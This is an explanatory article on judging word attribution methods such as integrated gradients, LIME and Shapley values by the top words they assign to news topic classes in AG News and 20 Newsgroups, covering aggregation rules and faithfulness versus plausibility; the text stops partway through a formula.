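# Judging word attribution methods by the top words of news topic classifiers

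## News topic classifiers, word attribution and the two meanings of a good explanation

A topic classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as Sports or Business. Its developers train it on labelled texts and then measure how often it picks the right label for new ones. A typical input is a news item from the 2004 Olympics with the headline "Athletics: Dominant Phillips takes long jump gold", followed by one sentence on how the American Dwight Phillips won the final in Athens with his opening leap. The item is labelled Sports in Hugging Face's *ag news*, an online copy of the dataset that contains it.

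The label alone does not show which of the item's 38 words the classifier relied on. It might have been "Olympic" or "jump", or even "Athens", which in the summer of 2004 probably appeared more in sports news than anywhere else. An attribution method scores each word of an input for its contribution to the classifier's output. Researchers often judge such a method by whether the words it scores highest suit the topic. It is much less clear how far a suitable list shows that the method has found the words the classifier used.

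### The two usual datasets

Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built AG News, the dataset that contains the Phillips item. They started from 496,835 categorised articles from more than 2,000 news sources. An academic search engine named ComeToMyHead had gathered the articles, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "ag_news"*. They kept the four largest categories (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech) and used only the title and short description of each article. An early version of their paper, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), reports that they drew 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items at random from each category, for totals of 120,000 and 7,600. The four classes are therefore the same size, although the source had almost twice as many World articles as Sci/Tech ones. Random guessing gets 25% right. The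 texts still contain some news agency names and scraps of web markup.

20 Newsgroups is older and, despite its name, contains discussion messages rather than news. UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999) describes 20,000 messages from Usenet, an early internet discussion system, with 1,000 from each of twenty groups such as rec.sport.hockey, sci.space and talk.politics.guns. Each message's label is the group it appeared in. About 4% of the messages went to more than one group, so their single label is partly arbitrary. The messages also include headers, signatures and quotations from earlier messages. The version in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, has around 18,000 posts, 11,314 of them for training. According to scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, the test posts were written after the training posts.

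### Exact scores in a linear classifier

For one kind of classifier, attribution needs no special method. A linear bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and works only from how often each word occurs. Its score for class $c$ is

$$s_c(x) = b_c + \sum_i w_{c,i}\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the count of word $i$, $w_{c,i}$ is the weight that training gave this word for this class, and $b_c$ is a constant. The class with the highest score wins. The contribution of word $i$ is its weight times its value, $w_{c,i}\,x_i$.

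Suppose a text has "Olympic" once, "gold" twice and "final" once, and the constants are zero. With invented weights, the sums look like this:

| Word | Count | Weight, Sports | Contribution, Sports | Weight, Business | Contribution, Business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olympic | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| gold | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| final | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 3.8 | | 0.6 |

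Sports wins. Delete "Olympic" and the Sports score falls by exactly 2.0, whatever other words the text contains. Note that "gold" adds more to Business than to Sports. This may look odd in a text about the Olympics, but it is a plain fact about these weights, and an attribution method that hid it would be wrong. (The sums are exact for the scores only. Most classifiers go on to turn scores into probabilities with a nonlinear function, and contributions to a probability do not add up in this way.)

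### Approximate scores in neural classifiers

A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding vector, and passes the vectors through layers that mix them. The effect of "gold" on the output therefore depends on the words around it, and no single weight measures it. Attribution methods differ in how they assign credit for the output to each word. Below, $F(x)$ is the network's score for one class and $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th word.

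Gradient times input is the nearest relative of the linear rule. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the input changes, a natural analogue of the linear weight:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Attribution by gradient fails where the function is flat. For example, the output of a one-variable network might climb from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stay at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it produced the entire output.

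To repair this, they proposed integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in output. The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. A weakness of the method is that the scores depend on the choice of baseline $x'$, and the usual choice for text, a vector of zeros, is not the embedding of any actual word.

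Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and hands the score back through the network one layer at a time. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give its simplest rule as

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_j\,w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'}\,w_{j'k} + \epsilon}\,R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ in the upper layer, $z_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in the lower one, $w_{jk}$ is the weight between them and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. With $\epsilon = 0$ every layer's relevances sum to the same total, the output score. The scores carry a sign, which can be informative. In a sci.med message that their network classified correctly, "sickness" and "discomfort" counted for the medical class while "astronaut" and "Shuttle" counted against it. The objection, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised, is that two networks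 with identical outputs for every possible input can receive different relevance scores, because the rule depends on how the network is wired.

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. It replaces one word with a blank or some other stand-in and records the drop in the score:

$$a_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

The problem here is the stand-in for the removed word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may never have seen such gaps in training, in which case the drop reflects its behaviour on unfamiliar input more than the word's role.

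LIME removes many words at once, at random, and does this many times over. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, then fit a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on these thinned-out copies:

$$\min_a \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(F(z) - a \cdot z'\big)^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ non-zero entries in } a$$

The vector $z'$ has a 1 for each word that copy $z$ kept and a 0 for each word it lost. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, and the fitted coefficients $a_i$ are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that no linear model fits well if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to the original text.

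Shapley values come from the economics of cost sharing. One adds the words to an empty text in some order, notes how much the score changes when word $i$ arrives, and averages over all orders. The Phillips item has 38 words and so about $5 \times 10^{44}$ orders, which is why in practice people sample $M$ of them:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[F\big(P_i^m \cup \{i\}\big) - F\big(P_i^m\big)\Big]$$

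where $P_i^m$ is the set of words that precede word $i$ in the $m$-th order. Even the sampled version is expensive, because each order takes as many runs of the network as there are words, and most of those runs are on fragments unlike anything in the training data.

On the linear classifier of the table, all of these formulas give weight times value, provided the baseline is zero and LIME may use enough words. Their scores differ once words interact. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because the smaller value sets the output. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at zero if either variable is zero. Both sets of scores add up to the correct total, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other is "somewhat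 subjective". Deciding which method to believe on a real network therefore requires a test beyond checking that the scores add up.

(Researchers also speak of the "influence" of training examples on a prediction, which Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, measured on AG News, and this is a different quantity from the contribution of the words in the input.)

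### Faithfulness and plausibility

People who call an explanation good may mean that it is plausible or that it is faithful. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model used to reach its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping the two apart.

They show the gap with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words sensible and the highlighted punctuation silly, so they would get better at spotting the classifier's mistakes. The system is therefore useful and often plausible, but it is entirely unfaithful, because the highlighting has nothing to do with how the classifier arrived at its label. Random words can easily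 look sensible in a news item. By a rough count, 11 of the 27 content words in the Phillips item relate to sport or winning, such as "jump", "titles" and "leap", so three content words picked at random would include at least one of them about four times in five.

A faithful explanation can also look absurd. In scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a linear classifier of newsgroup messages has "caltech" among its five strongest words for alt.atheism. The word comes from e-mail addresses and has no obvious connection to atheism, but the explanation is faithful because a word's contribution in a linear model is exact.

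Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality. They reason that anyone who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input where it fails. They therefore prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Madsen and colleagues suggest measuring this by checking whether the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when somebody alters the input, using only kinds of alteration that the model was trained on.

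Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still makes this distinction, treating agreement with words that human annotators marked as a proxy for plausibility only. Sun also found that explanations made of pairs of phrases did well on most measures but showed a trade-off between agreement with the annotators and one common measure of faithfulness.

### The top-word check

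In the top-word check, a researcher trains a topic classifier, runs an attribution method on many documents, pools the scores into a list of the highest-scoring words for each class, and judges whether the words fit the class. "Coach" under Sports and "treasury" under Business count in the method's favour, while "the" and "said" count against it. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, a person who judges the list this way is measuring plausibility, but researchers who cite it in support of the method usually intend it as evidence of faithfulness.

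Topic classification suits this check because single words carry so much of the signal. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on counts of the 50,000 most frequent words in AG News, and it mislabelled 11.19% of the test items. Reweighting the counts to favour rarer words reduced the error to 10.36%. The best model they compared, which also used phrases of up to five words, had an error of 7.64%, less than three percentage points lower. In fact-checking, by contrast, the program must compare a claim with a piece of evidence, and Sun notes that scores for individual words miss what matters, such as whether the same name occurs in both. A reader would learn very little from a list of top words for the class "supported".

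The other attraction is that anyone can judge the words, since it takes no training to see that "coach" belongs with Sports. But people can judge too generously. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applied LIME to a classifier that separated the electronics newsgroup from the cryptography one with 92% accuracy. For one document, LIME picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every trial. The paper counted all three as relevant in content, which made the classifier "seem very credible", even though Sternlight is a surname and Netcom was an internet provider.

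## How a list of top words is made and scored against a topic

An attribution method returns 38 scores for the Phillips item and about 70,000 for all 1,900 Sports items in the AG News test set. A top-word list keeps only $k$ words for the class, where $k$ is typically between 10 and 100. Reducing the scores to this list takes several decisions, and each can change the list even when the classifier and the attribution method stay the same. A reader who judges the method by seeing "coach" at the top of the Sports list is therefore judging these decisions too.

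### Documents, class and sign

To make a word list for Sports, one has to choose between the documents labelled Sports and those the classifier called Sports. *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (Hou and Castanon, 2023) pools scores by the classifier's prediction. *Class Explanations* (Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2023) uses only documents on which label and prediction agree. The choice matters when the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose a football club sells shares, and the classifier files the report under Business although its label is Sports. Pooling by prediction puts "shares" in the Business list, where it correctly describes what the classifier did, whereas pooling by label puts the same score in the Sports list, where it looks like an error of the attribution method. Leaving out the mistakes avoids this, but a classifier's quirks are easiest to see in its mistakes.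 Saynova and colleagues point out that one can also run their procedure on the mistakes alone.

A score also needs a sign, because a word can count against a class, as "astronaut" did in the medical message of Samek and colleagues. *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* (2026) gives an example from AG News, using a classifier that learns logical rules about which words are present. Under one training rule, "nasa" scored −0.59 for Sci/Tech, so it counted against the class where most people would expect to find it. Ranking words by the absolute value of their scores would move "nasa" up the Sci/Tech list and make the list look better. Under two other training rules, "nasa" scored 1.00, the highest value in the class.

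Ranking by size alone is common all the same. As Okeson, Caruana and colleagues found in *Summarize with Caution* (2021), all ten of the developers they interviewed used rankings by mean absolute score, which the popular SHAP software produces by default. It also matters whether one drops the sign before or after averaging. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) gives both formulas, for sensor data rather than text:

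$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\right| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i|$$

Here $a_i$ is a word's score in document $i$. If a word scores +0.6 in half of its documents and −0.6 in the other half, the formula on the left gives 0 and the one on the right gives 0.6. Neither formula shows whether a word counts for or against Sports, so a list of words that favour Sports needs the plain signed average. With two classes, a negative score for one is a positive score for the other, and Saynova and colleagues use this to sort their words into two lists. With four classes, a negative score for Sports doesn't show which of the other three the word favours.

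### Joining pieces into words

Most current language models split less common words into pieces, and the attribution method scores each piece. For example, if "midfielder" is split into "mid" (0.1), "field" (0.3) and "er" (0.2), adding the scores gives the word 0.6, taking the largest gives 0.3 and averaging gives 0.2. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds them, which keeps the document's total score unchanged. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2021) takes the largest. Adding can give long, unusual words, including names, higher scores just because they have more pieces. Taking the largest ignores any piece that counted against the class.

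A list can also keep word pieces as they are. Hou and Castanon's AG News lists contain "ONDON" and "ASHINGTON", which are pieces of "LONDON" and "WASHINGTON" as capitalized at the start of news agency reports. A judge would be unlikely to assign "ONDON" to any topic, but might accept "London" as a World word.

Inflected forms make a list look richer than it is. In a later list by Rönnqvist and colleagues for the class Interactive discussion, the top 15 words include "answer", "answers", "answered" and "answerer", as well as "forum" and "forums", and "thread" and "threads". Merging these forms would leave 10 entries. A judge who approves of "answer" will also approve of its other three forms, so what is essentially one word counts four times in the score.

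### Adding up over documents

Aggregation is the rule that combines a word's per-document scores into one score for the class. It probably changes lists more than any other step. In an invented example for Sports, "said" occurs in 900 documents with a mean score of 0.05, "coach" occurs in 30 with a mean of 0.8, and a certain player's name occurs in one, where it scores 1.5.

| Rule | "said" | "coach" | Player's name | Top word |
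| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 45 | 24 | 1.5 | "said" |
| Square root of the sum | 6.7 | 4.9 | 1.2 | "said" |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.5 | the name |
| Mean, if in at least 5 documents | 0.05 | 0.8 | dropped | "coach" |
| Sum ÷ (number of documents + 10) | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.14 | "coach" |

The last rule takes the mean after adding ten imaginary documents in which the word scores zero. This hardly changes the score of "said" but divides the name's score by eleven. The number ten is arbitrary, but here "coach" comes first with any number from 1 to 964.

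The sum is right to put "said" first in this example, because "said" contributed more to the Sports scores in total than "coach" did. The sum measures a word's total effect on the collection, and the mean measures its effect where it occurs. Both describe the classifier accurately if the scores are faithful. The frequency-aware rules come out ahead because their lists are more useful to a reader, which doesn't make them more faithful.

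Ribeiro and colleagues used the square root of the summed absolute scores. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, objected that this lets common words such as "the" and "is" rise on the strength of many tiny scores. Besides the mean they proposed a rule that lowers the score of words that matter to many classes. Let $I_{w,c}$ be the square-root score of word $w$ for class $c$, and $p_{w,c}$ its share of the word's scores over all classes. Then

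$$H_w = -\sum_c p_{w,c}\log p_{w,c}, \qquad I^H_{w,c} = \left(1 - \frac{H_w - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_{w,c}$$

The entropy $H_w$ is zero for a word that scores in only one class and highest for a word that scores equally in all classes. If "said" has the same score in all four AG News classes, the bracketed term is 0 and the word drops out of the list. If "coach" and the name score only in Sports, the bracketed term is 1 for both, so they keep their scores of 4.9 and 1.2, and "coach" ranks first.

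Van der Linden and colleagues tried the three rules on LIME scores for a neural network that classified 20 Newsgroups messages with about 75% accuracy. They deleted words from each message in the order of each rule's pooled ranking and measured how far the network's confidence fell. The square-root rule did only slightly better than a random order. The mean rule did clearly better, and the entropy rule did best.

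Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, came to a different result. They used an attribution method named Anchor, which gives a yes or a no instead of a graded score. A word is an anchor if the classifier very probably keeps its label as long as that word stays in place while a language model randomly replaces others. For each word one can then count the occurrences as an anchor, $A^+$, and the other occurrences, $A^-$. Their own aggregation rule compares the word's share of all anchors with its share of all non-anchors:

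$$q(w) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w')} - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\cdot\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w')}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine rather than noise, set to 0.5 in the paper. In the same example, suppose "said" is an anchor in 45 of its 900 occurrences, "coach" in 24 of 30 and the name in its only occurrence, and the class has 1,000 anchors and 10,000 non-anchors in total. The scores are then 0.0045 for "said", 0.0474 for "coach" and 0.002 for the name. "Said" is an anchor more often than "coach", but its score is much lower because it also makes up a large share of the non-anchors.

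Mor and colleagues compared the rules on two sets of tweets and two sets of Amazon reviews. They deleted the top 20 words of each class and measured the fall in the classifier's probability for that class. The mean did worst. The probability fell fastest at first with their own rule, but the square root and the entropy rule performed about as well overall.

The conflict over the mean probably comes from how the two groups deleted words. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked words in each message, so a rare word with a high mean could be deleted even if only one message contained it. Mor and colleagues deleted only the 20 listed words, and deleting 20 very rare words leaves almost every document unchanged. The attribution methods also differed, so this may not be the full explanation. If it is right, the mean can rank the words within a document well but still produce a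 poor top 20, which is the list a judge sees.

The word lists differed much more than the deletion results. For genuine toy reviews, as opposed to spam, the mean gave "narrower", "tipping", "mouths" and "faint". The square root gave "not", "but", "it" and "the", with "disappointment" fifth. The list from Mor and colleagues' rule began with "not", "but", "disappointment", "broke" and "small". On tweets about the coronavirus, the square root ranked "co", probably a scrap of a shortened web link, eleventh, while their rule ranked it below 700th. They argue from how the words look that their lists are more useful than the square root's, and concede that the deletion measure does not capture the advantage.

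### Rare words, stop words and the cut

The crudest way to keep names from filling a list is to set a minimum frequency. In some of their runs, Mor and colleagues dropped words that occurred fewer than five times, and Saynova and colleagues dropped words found in only one or two documents. Neither threshold would remove "coach" in the example, but a threshold of 50 would remove both it and the name. A threshold may also remove a rare word that decided how its document was classified. Some developers interviewed by Okeson and colleagues complained that averages already miss rare but powerful features.

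Stop words are very common words, such as "the", "of" and "also", that carry little meaning on their own. Without a filter, they can take up most of a list. *DocXEval* (2026) counted how often each word in a set of scanned documents scored in the top 1% of its document. Stop words dominated in every dataset, which *DocXEval* attributes largely to their frequency. A word that occurs in every document has many more chances to be counted than a less common word such as "coach".

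Mor and colleagues removed stop words in their faster runs because they considered them uninformative to the user. In a top-word check, this makes any attribution method's list look better, even if the method scores words at random, and it hides any real reliance on "said". It may also hide differences between the methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) recorded which kinds of words several attribution methods ranked first, over ten models trained from different random seeds. The methods differed on the same models, so some of the preference for certain kinds of words must come from the method rather than the classifier.

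Hou and Castanon weight the words instead of filtering them, multiplying each pooled score by the word's rarity in 50,000 random Wikipedia articles. If "said" occurs in one article in five and "coach" in one in a hundred, the usual logarithmic weights are 1.6 and 4.6, and the sums of 45 and 24 become 72 and 111. "Coach" now leads because of its rarity in Wikipedia. The weighting probably also helped "ONDON" into the lists, since city names seldom appear in capitals in Wikipedia, so the fragment counts as rare.

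The last step is to choose $k$, the number of words to list. Van der Linden and colleagues show 10 words per class, Mor and colleagues work with 20, Hou and Castanon compare lists of 50, and Rönnqvist and colleagues evaluate 100 but print 15. A short list tends to make the method look better, because the top words have the largest scores and are usually the least noisy. It can also make the method look worse, for example when a plain mean puts rare words first.

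### Words that survive retraining

A word can also reach the top by an accident of training. In *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (2022), Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues extended their earlier method for finding the words that reach it repeatedly. Their data were 38,760 web texts in eight genres, such as How-to, Lyrical and Narrative. In each of 100 rounds they

1. shuffled the texts and trained a language model, XLM-R, on about two thirds of them;
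2. ran integrated gradients on the remaining third and scaled each document's scores to the same overall size;
3. kept the 20 highest-scoring words of every correctly classified document.

They then averaged each word's scores and dropped words selected in too few rounds. The threshold was 60% of rounds in 2021 and 70% in 2022.

Before this filter was applied, the lists were close to nonsense. For Informational description, a class on which the models performed very consistently, the ten best words included "lollies", "verdant", "forebears", "gerald" and "colin", with scores between 0.79 and 0.93. "Colin" was selected in three of 100 rounds, and the others in one. The highest-ranked word to pass the threshold was "abstract", in 45th place, with a score of 0.56 and a selection rate of 98%. To collect 100 stable words for a class, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.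 No word passed for the class Spoken, on which the models did badly.

Rarity explains part of this instability. A word that occurs in a single document can be scored only in the rounds that hold that document back, about 33 of the 100, so it cannot reach 70%. A word in two documents can be scored in about 56 rounds, and a word in three documents in about 70. The filter therefore acts partly as a minimum frequency requirement, and the player's name in the example would fail it however well the attribution method worked. But rarity does not explain why a word with 33 chances succeeds in only one, so the training or the attribution must also vary a good deal.

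For comparison, they selected words by weight from a linear classifier trained on the same splits. Its top 100 words had a mean selection rate of 92%, compared with 74% for the network. The comparison is somewhat loose, because they took the 1,000 strongest words per class from the linear classifier in each round but only 20 per document from the network.

The filtered lists look sensible, with "recipe", "ingredients" and "preheat" for How-to and "lyrics" and "poem" for Lyrical. "To" is sixth for How-to, so the filter does not remove stop words that the models use consistently. It also keeps shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the dataset but have nothing to do with the topic. For example, "lyricsmode", the name of a website, was selected in 91% of rounds. Keeping such words counts in the method's favour if the aim is faithfulness, since a classifier may well have learned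 the names of websites. The threshold still matters for borderline words. In the 2021 lists, "lollies" was included for the Narrative class with a selection rate of 66%, but the stricter threshold of 2022 would have excluded it.

Making one set of lists requires training a hundred models. The lists describe what such models tend to learn, and the filter may have removed a word that one particular classifier relied on.

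### Separating domain words from stop words

Saynova and colleagues keep stop words but separate them from the other words. They trained a classifier to tell speeches by Sweden's Social Democrats from speeches by the Moderates, the main party of the right. Two people who tried this on 100 speeches got 58% and 56% right, while the classifier got 78% right on its test set. The researchers suspect the classifier picked up small differences in how often speakers use ordinary words, which people do not notice. If so, a list that is faithful to the classifier must include some stop words.

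They took LIME's ten strongest words from each correctly classified speech. After they removed words found in only one or two documents, 1,456 words remained for the Moderates and 1,334 for the Social Democrats. They sorted these words in two ways. One used the mean, which is the sum of a word's LIME scores divided by all its occurrences, including those where LIME did not select it. Sorting by the mean put "vänsterregering" (left-wing government) and "bidragsberoende" (benefits dependency) near the top of the Moderate list and the Swedish words for "as" and "one" at the bottom.

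The other way ignored the LIME scores. It represented each word by its embedding vector from a separate model of general Swedish, found the direction in which the vectors varied most (the first principal component), and sorted the words along it. "Budgetpropositionen" (the budget bill) and "skattehöjningar" (tax increases) came near one end, and "vackra" (beautiful) near the other. This is a neat way to find political vocabulary, but it weakens the list as evidence for LIME, which only supplied the pool of words. A pool drawn at random from the same speeches would probably have the budget bill near the top too.

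The classifier was more accurate on speeches whose ten words leaned towards the political end, which is one sign that the distinction tells us something about the classifier. It was right on 186 of these 211 speeches (88.15%), compared with 1,413 of the 1,789 that leaned the other way (78.98%). Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, but speeches full of policy terms may simply be easier to classify, whichever words LIME picks out.

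### Three scores for a finished list

Many researchers only look at the list and comment on it. Those who want a number have several options, and the simplest is precision at $k$, the share of the listed words that also occur in a reference list $R$ for the topic:

$$P@k = \frac{|L_k \cap R|}{k}$$

If the top five words for Sports are "said", "coach", "Olympic", "Reuters" and "cup", and the reference list has "coach", "Olympic", "cup", "season" and "goal", precision at 5 is 3/5. The result depends heavily on the reference list. If the list lacks "coaches" or the names of famous players, those words count as errors. Having people or language models rate the words directly has its own difficulties.

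A class-association score replaces the reference list with word counts. It measures how far a word is domain-correlated, meaning here that it occurs more often in texts of one class than in the others. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often the word and the class occur together with what one would expect if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log_2\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} = \log_2\frac{P(c \mid w)}{P(c)}$$

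Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents in each of four classes, and "coach" occurs in 30 Sports documents and 10 documents from other classes. Sports makes up 75% of the documents with "coach" and 25% of the whole collection, so the PMI of "coach" with Sports is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$. The player's name, which occurs in only one Sports document, gets the maximum, $\log_2 4 = 2$. PMI can therefore rank rare words too high, as the mean does.

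Smoothed log-odds correct this. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn proposed the formula in 2008 to find words that two bodies of text use unequally. With $y_w$ as the count of the word in the class, $n$ as the total number of words there, and $y'_w$ and $n'$ as the same figures for the other classes,

$$\delta_w = \log\frac{y_w+\alpha_w}{n+\alpha_0-y_w-\alpha_w} - \log\frac{y'_w+\alpha_w}{n'+\alpha_0-y'_w-\alpha_w}, \qquad z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{y_w+\alpha_w}+\frac{1}{y'_w+\alpha_w}}}$$

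The $\alpha_w$ are small extra counts that pull each word's estimated frequency towards its usual one, and $\alpha_0$ is their total. Dividing by the estimated standard error lowers the score of words with little evidence behind them. The values below are based on the assumptions that each document has 40 words, the word occurs once in each document that contains it, and its extra count is 1% of its total count.

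| Word | Sports documents | Other documents | PMI | Smoothed log-odds, $z$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "said" | 900 | 2,700 | 0 | 0 |
| "coach" | 30 | 10 | 1.58 | 6.0 |
| Player's name | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.6 |

To score the list, average either score over its $k$ words. These formulas don't use a classifier, so they can produce topical lists directly from labelled texts. They can also be applied to the attributions. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) separates words with positive and negative attribution scores into two pools, then aggregates the attributions by computing smoothed log-odds on the pools.

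Token overlap needs neither a reference list nor word counts. It is the share of top-ranked tokens that appear in the lists of more than one class, and Hou and Castanon calculate it over all pairs of the $C$ classes:

$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{\sum_{a<b}|L_a \cap L_b|}{\binom{C}{2}\,k}$$

Four classes make six pairs. If each list has five words and the only repeated word is "said", which is in all four lists, the overlap is 6/30, or 20%. If the only repeated word is in two lists, the overlap is 1/30, or about 3%. Rönnqvist and colleagues instead count the words that are unique to their class. In their 2021 lists, this was 82 of the top 100 on average. By that count, a word in two lists makes 2 of the 20 entries non-unique, or 10%, so the two measures can differ considerably on the same lists.

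Token overlap is based on the idea that a word that marks a text as Sports should not also mark it as Business. This is sound for "said" but less so for related topics, since "profits" can properly help to identify both Business and Sci/Tech articles. Low overlap is also easy to achieve without a good attribution method. Four lists of names that each occur in only one document have no overlap, and the entropy rule is designed to reduce overlap whichever method supplied the scores.

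## What a list of topical words can and cannot prove

Precision, class association and token overlap all measure how well the words on a list suit their topic, not whether the classifier used them. Many explanation methods have little other evidence to support them. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning examples that look reasonable.

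### Where a good or bad list comes from

Suppose "Tuesday" is among the top ten words for Sports. The collection may have many reports of Tuesday matches, so the word really does predict the label there. The classifier may have given it a large weight by an accident of training. The attribution method may have credited the wrong word, or an aggregation rule that sums scores may have ranked a common word above rarer ones. The list looks the same in all four cases. As Nauta and colleagues point out, a strange explanation can come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and nobody can tell which from the explanation alone.

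A good list is just as ambiguous. "Coach" may be on the list because the classifier relies on it, or because a rule favours words that are rare in Wikipedia.

A reader can see whether the words are topical and wants to know whether the list is faithful. The two properties combine in four ways, shown here with invented classifiers:

| | Faithful list | Unfaithful list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topical words | The classifier relies on "coach", and the list has "coach" | The classifier relies on agency names, and the list has "coach" |
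| Odd words | The classifier relies on agency names, and the list has "Reuters" | The classifier relies on "coach", and the list has "the" |

The top-word check finds the row, whereas the researcher needs the column.

A topical but unfaithful list probably does the most harm. A developer who sees "coach" in the list will expect the classifier to work on a newspaper that prints no agency names, but it will fail there. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, describe the same danger in the explanations that large language models write for their own answers, which people often find persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues care more than most about whether an explanation is useful, but they still hold that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

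A method scores badly on this check when it accurately reports that a classifier relies on odd words. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives a medical example, in which a classifier tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlights the background matches the outline of the tumour poorly but describes the flawed classifier correctly. Real newsgroup classifiers also rely on odd words, such as "caltech".

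A list of top words can help us judge the classifier if we already trust the attribution method, or judge the method if we already know what the classifier relies on. In a top-word check, we usually don't know whether the method is reliable or what the classifier relies on. A topical list could mean that the classifier uses topical words and the method reports them, but it also fits several other explanations.

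### Beating random words is too easy

One of these other hypotheses is luck, and it is easy to rule out. Suppose that 20% of the vocabulary fits Sports. Ten random words then include two that fit on average, and the chance of eight or more is

$$\sum_{j=8}^{10}\binom{10}{j}\,0.2^{\,j}\,0.8^{\,10-j} \approx 0.00008$$

This is about once in 12,800 draws. A list with eight sports words is almost certainly not a random draw from the vocabulary.

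But a bad attribution method does not draw from the whole vocabulary. It can only score words that occur in the documents, the documents are about sport, and the researcher has often removed the stop words. In the Phillips item, 11 of the 27 content words related to sport or winning, or 41%. If that share is typical, ten random content words from Sports articles pass the same test once in about 70 draws. The last two shares in this table are assumptions:

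| Where the ten words come from | Share that fits Sports | Chance of eight or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole vocabulary | 20% | 0.008% |
| Content words of Sports articles | 41% | 1.4% |
| Words more common in Sports than elsewhere | 70% | 38% |
| Words much more common in Sports than elsewhere | 90% | 93% |

So a method could pick words at random from the last group and nearly always pass. Finding that group takes only labelled articles and a program that counts words.

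Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, show how well counting does. They had 10,000 paragraphs from research papers on ten types of cancer and wanted to list the typical words of each type. They compared three scores:

- tf-idf, which is a word's frequency in a paragraph multiplied by a weight for its rarity in the whole collection, summed over the paragraphs of the class;
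- relevance propagation on a linear classifier, which for such a simple model is just weight times value, summed in the same way;
- a direct count of how many paragraphs contain the word in this class and in the others.

For the direct count, let $T$ be the share of the class's documents that contain the word. Let $F$ be the average of this share over the other classes, plus its standard deviation. The score is

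$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left[\max(T-F,\,0) + \frac{\min\big(\max(T/F,\,1),\,4\big)-1}{3}\right]$$

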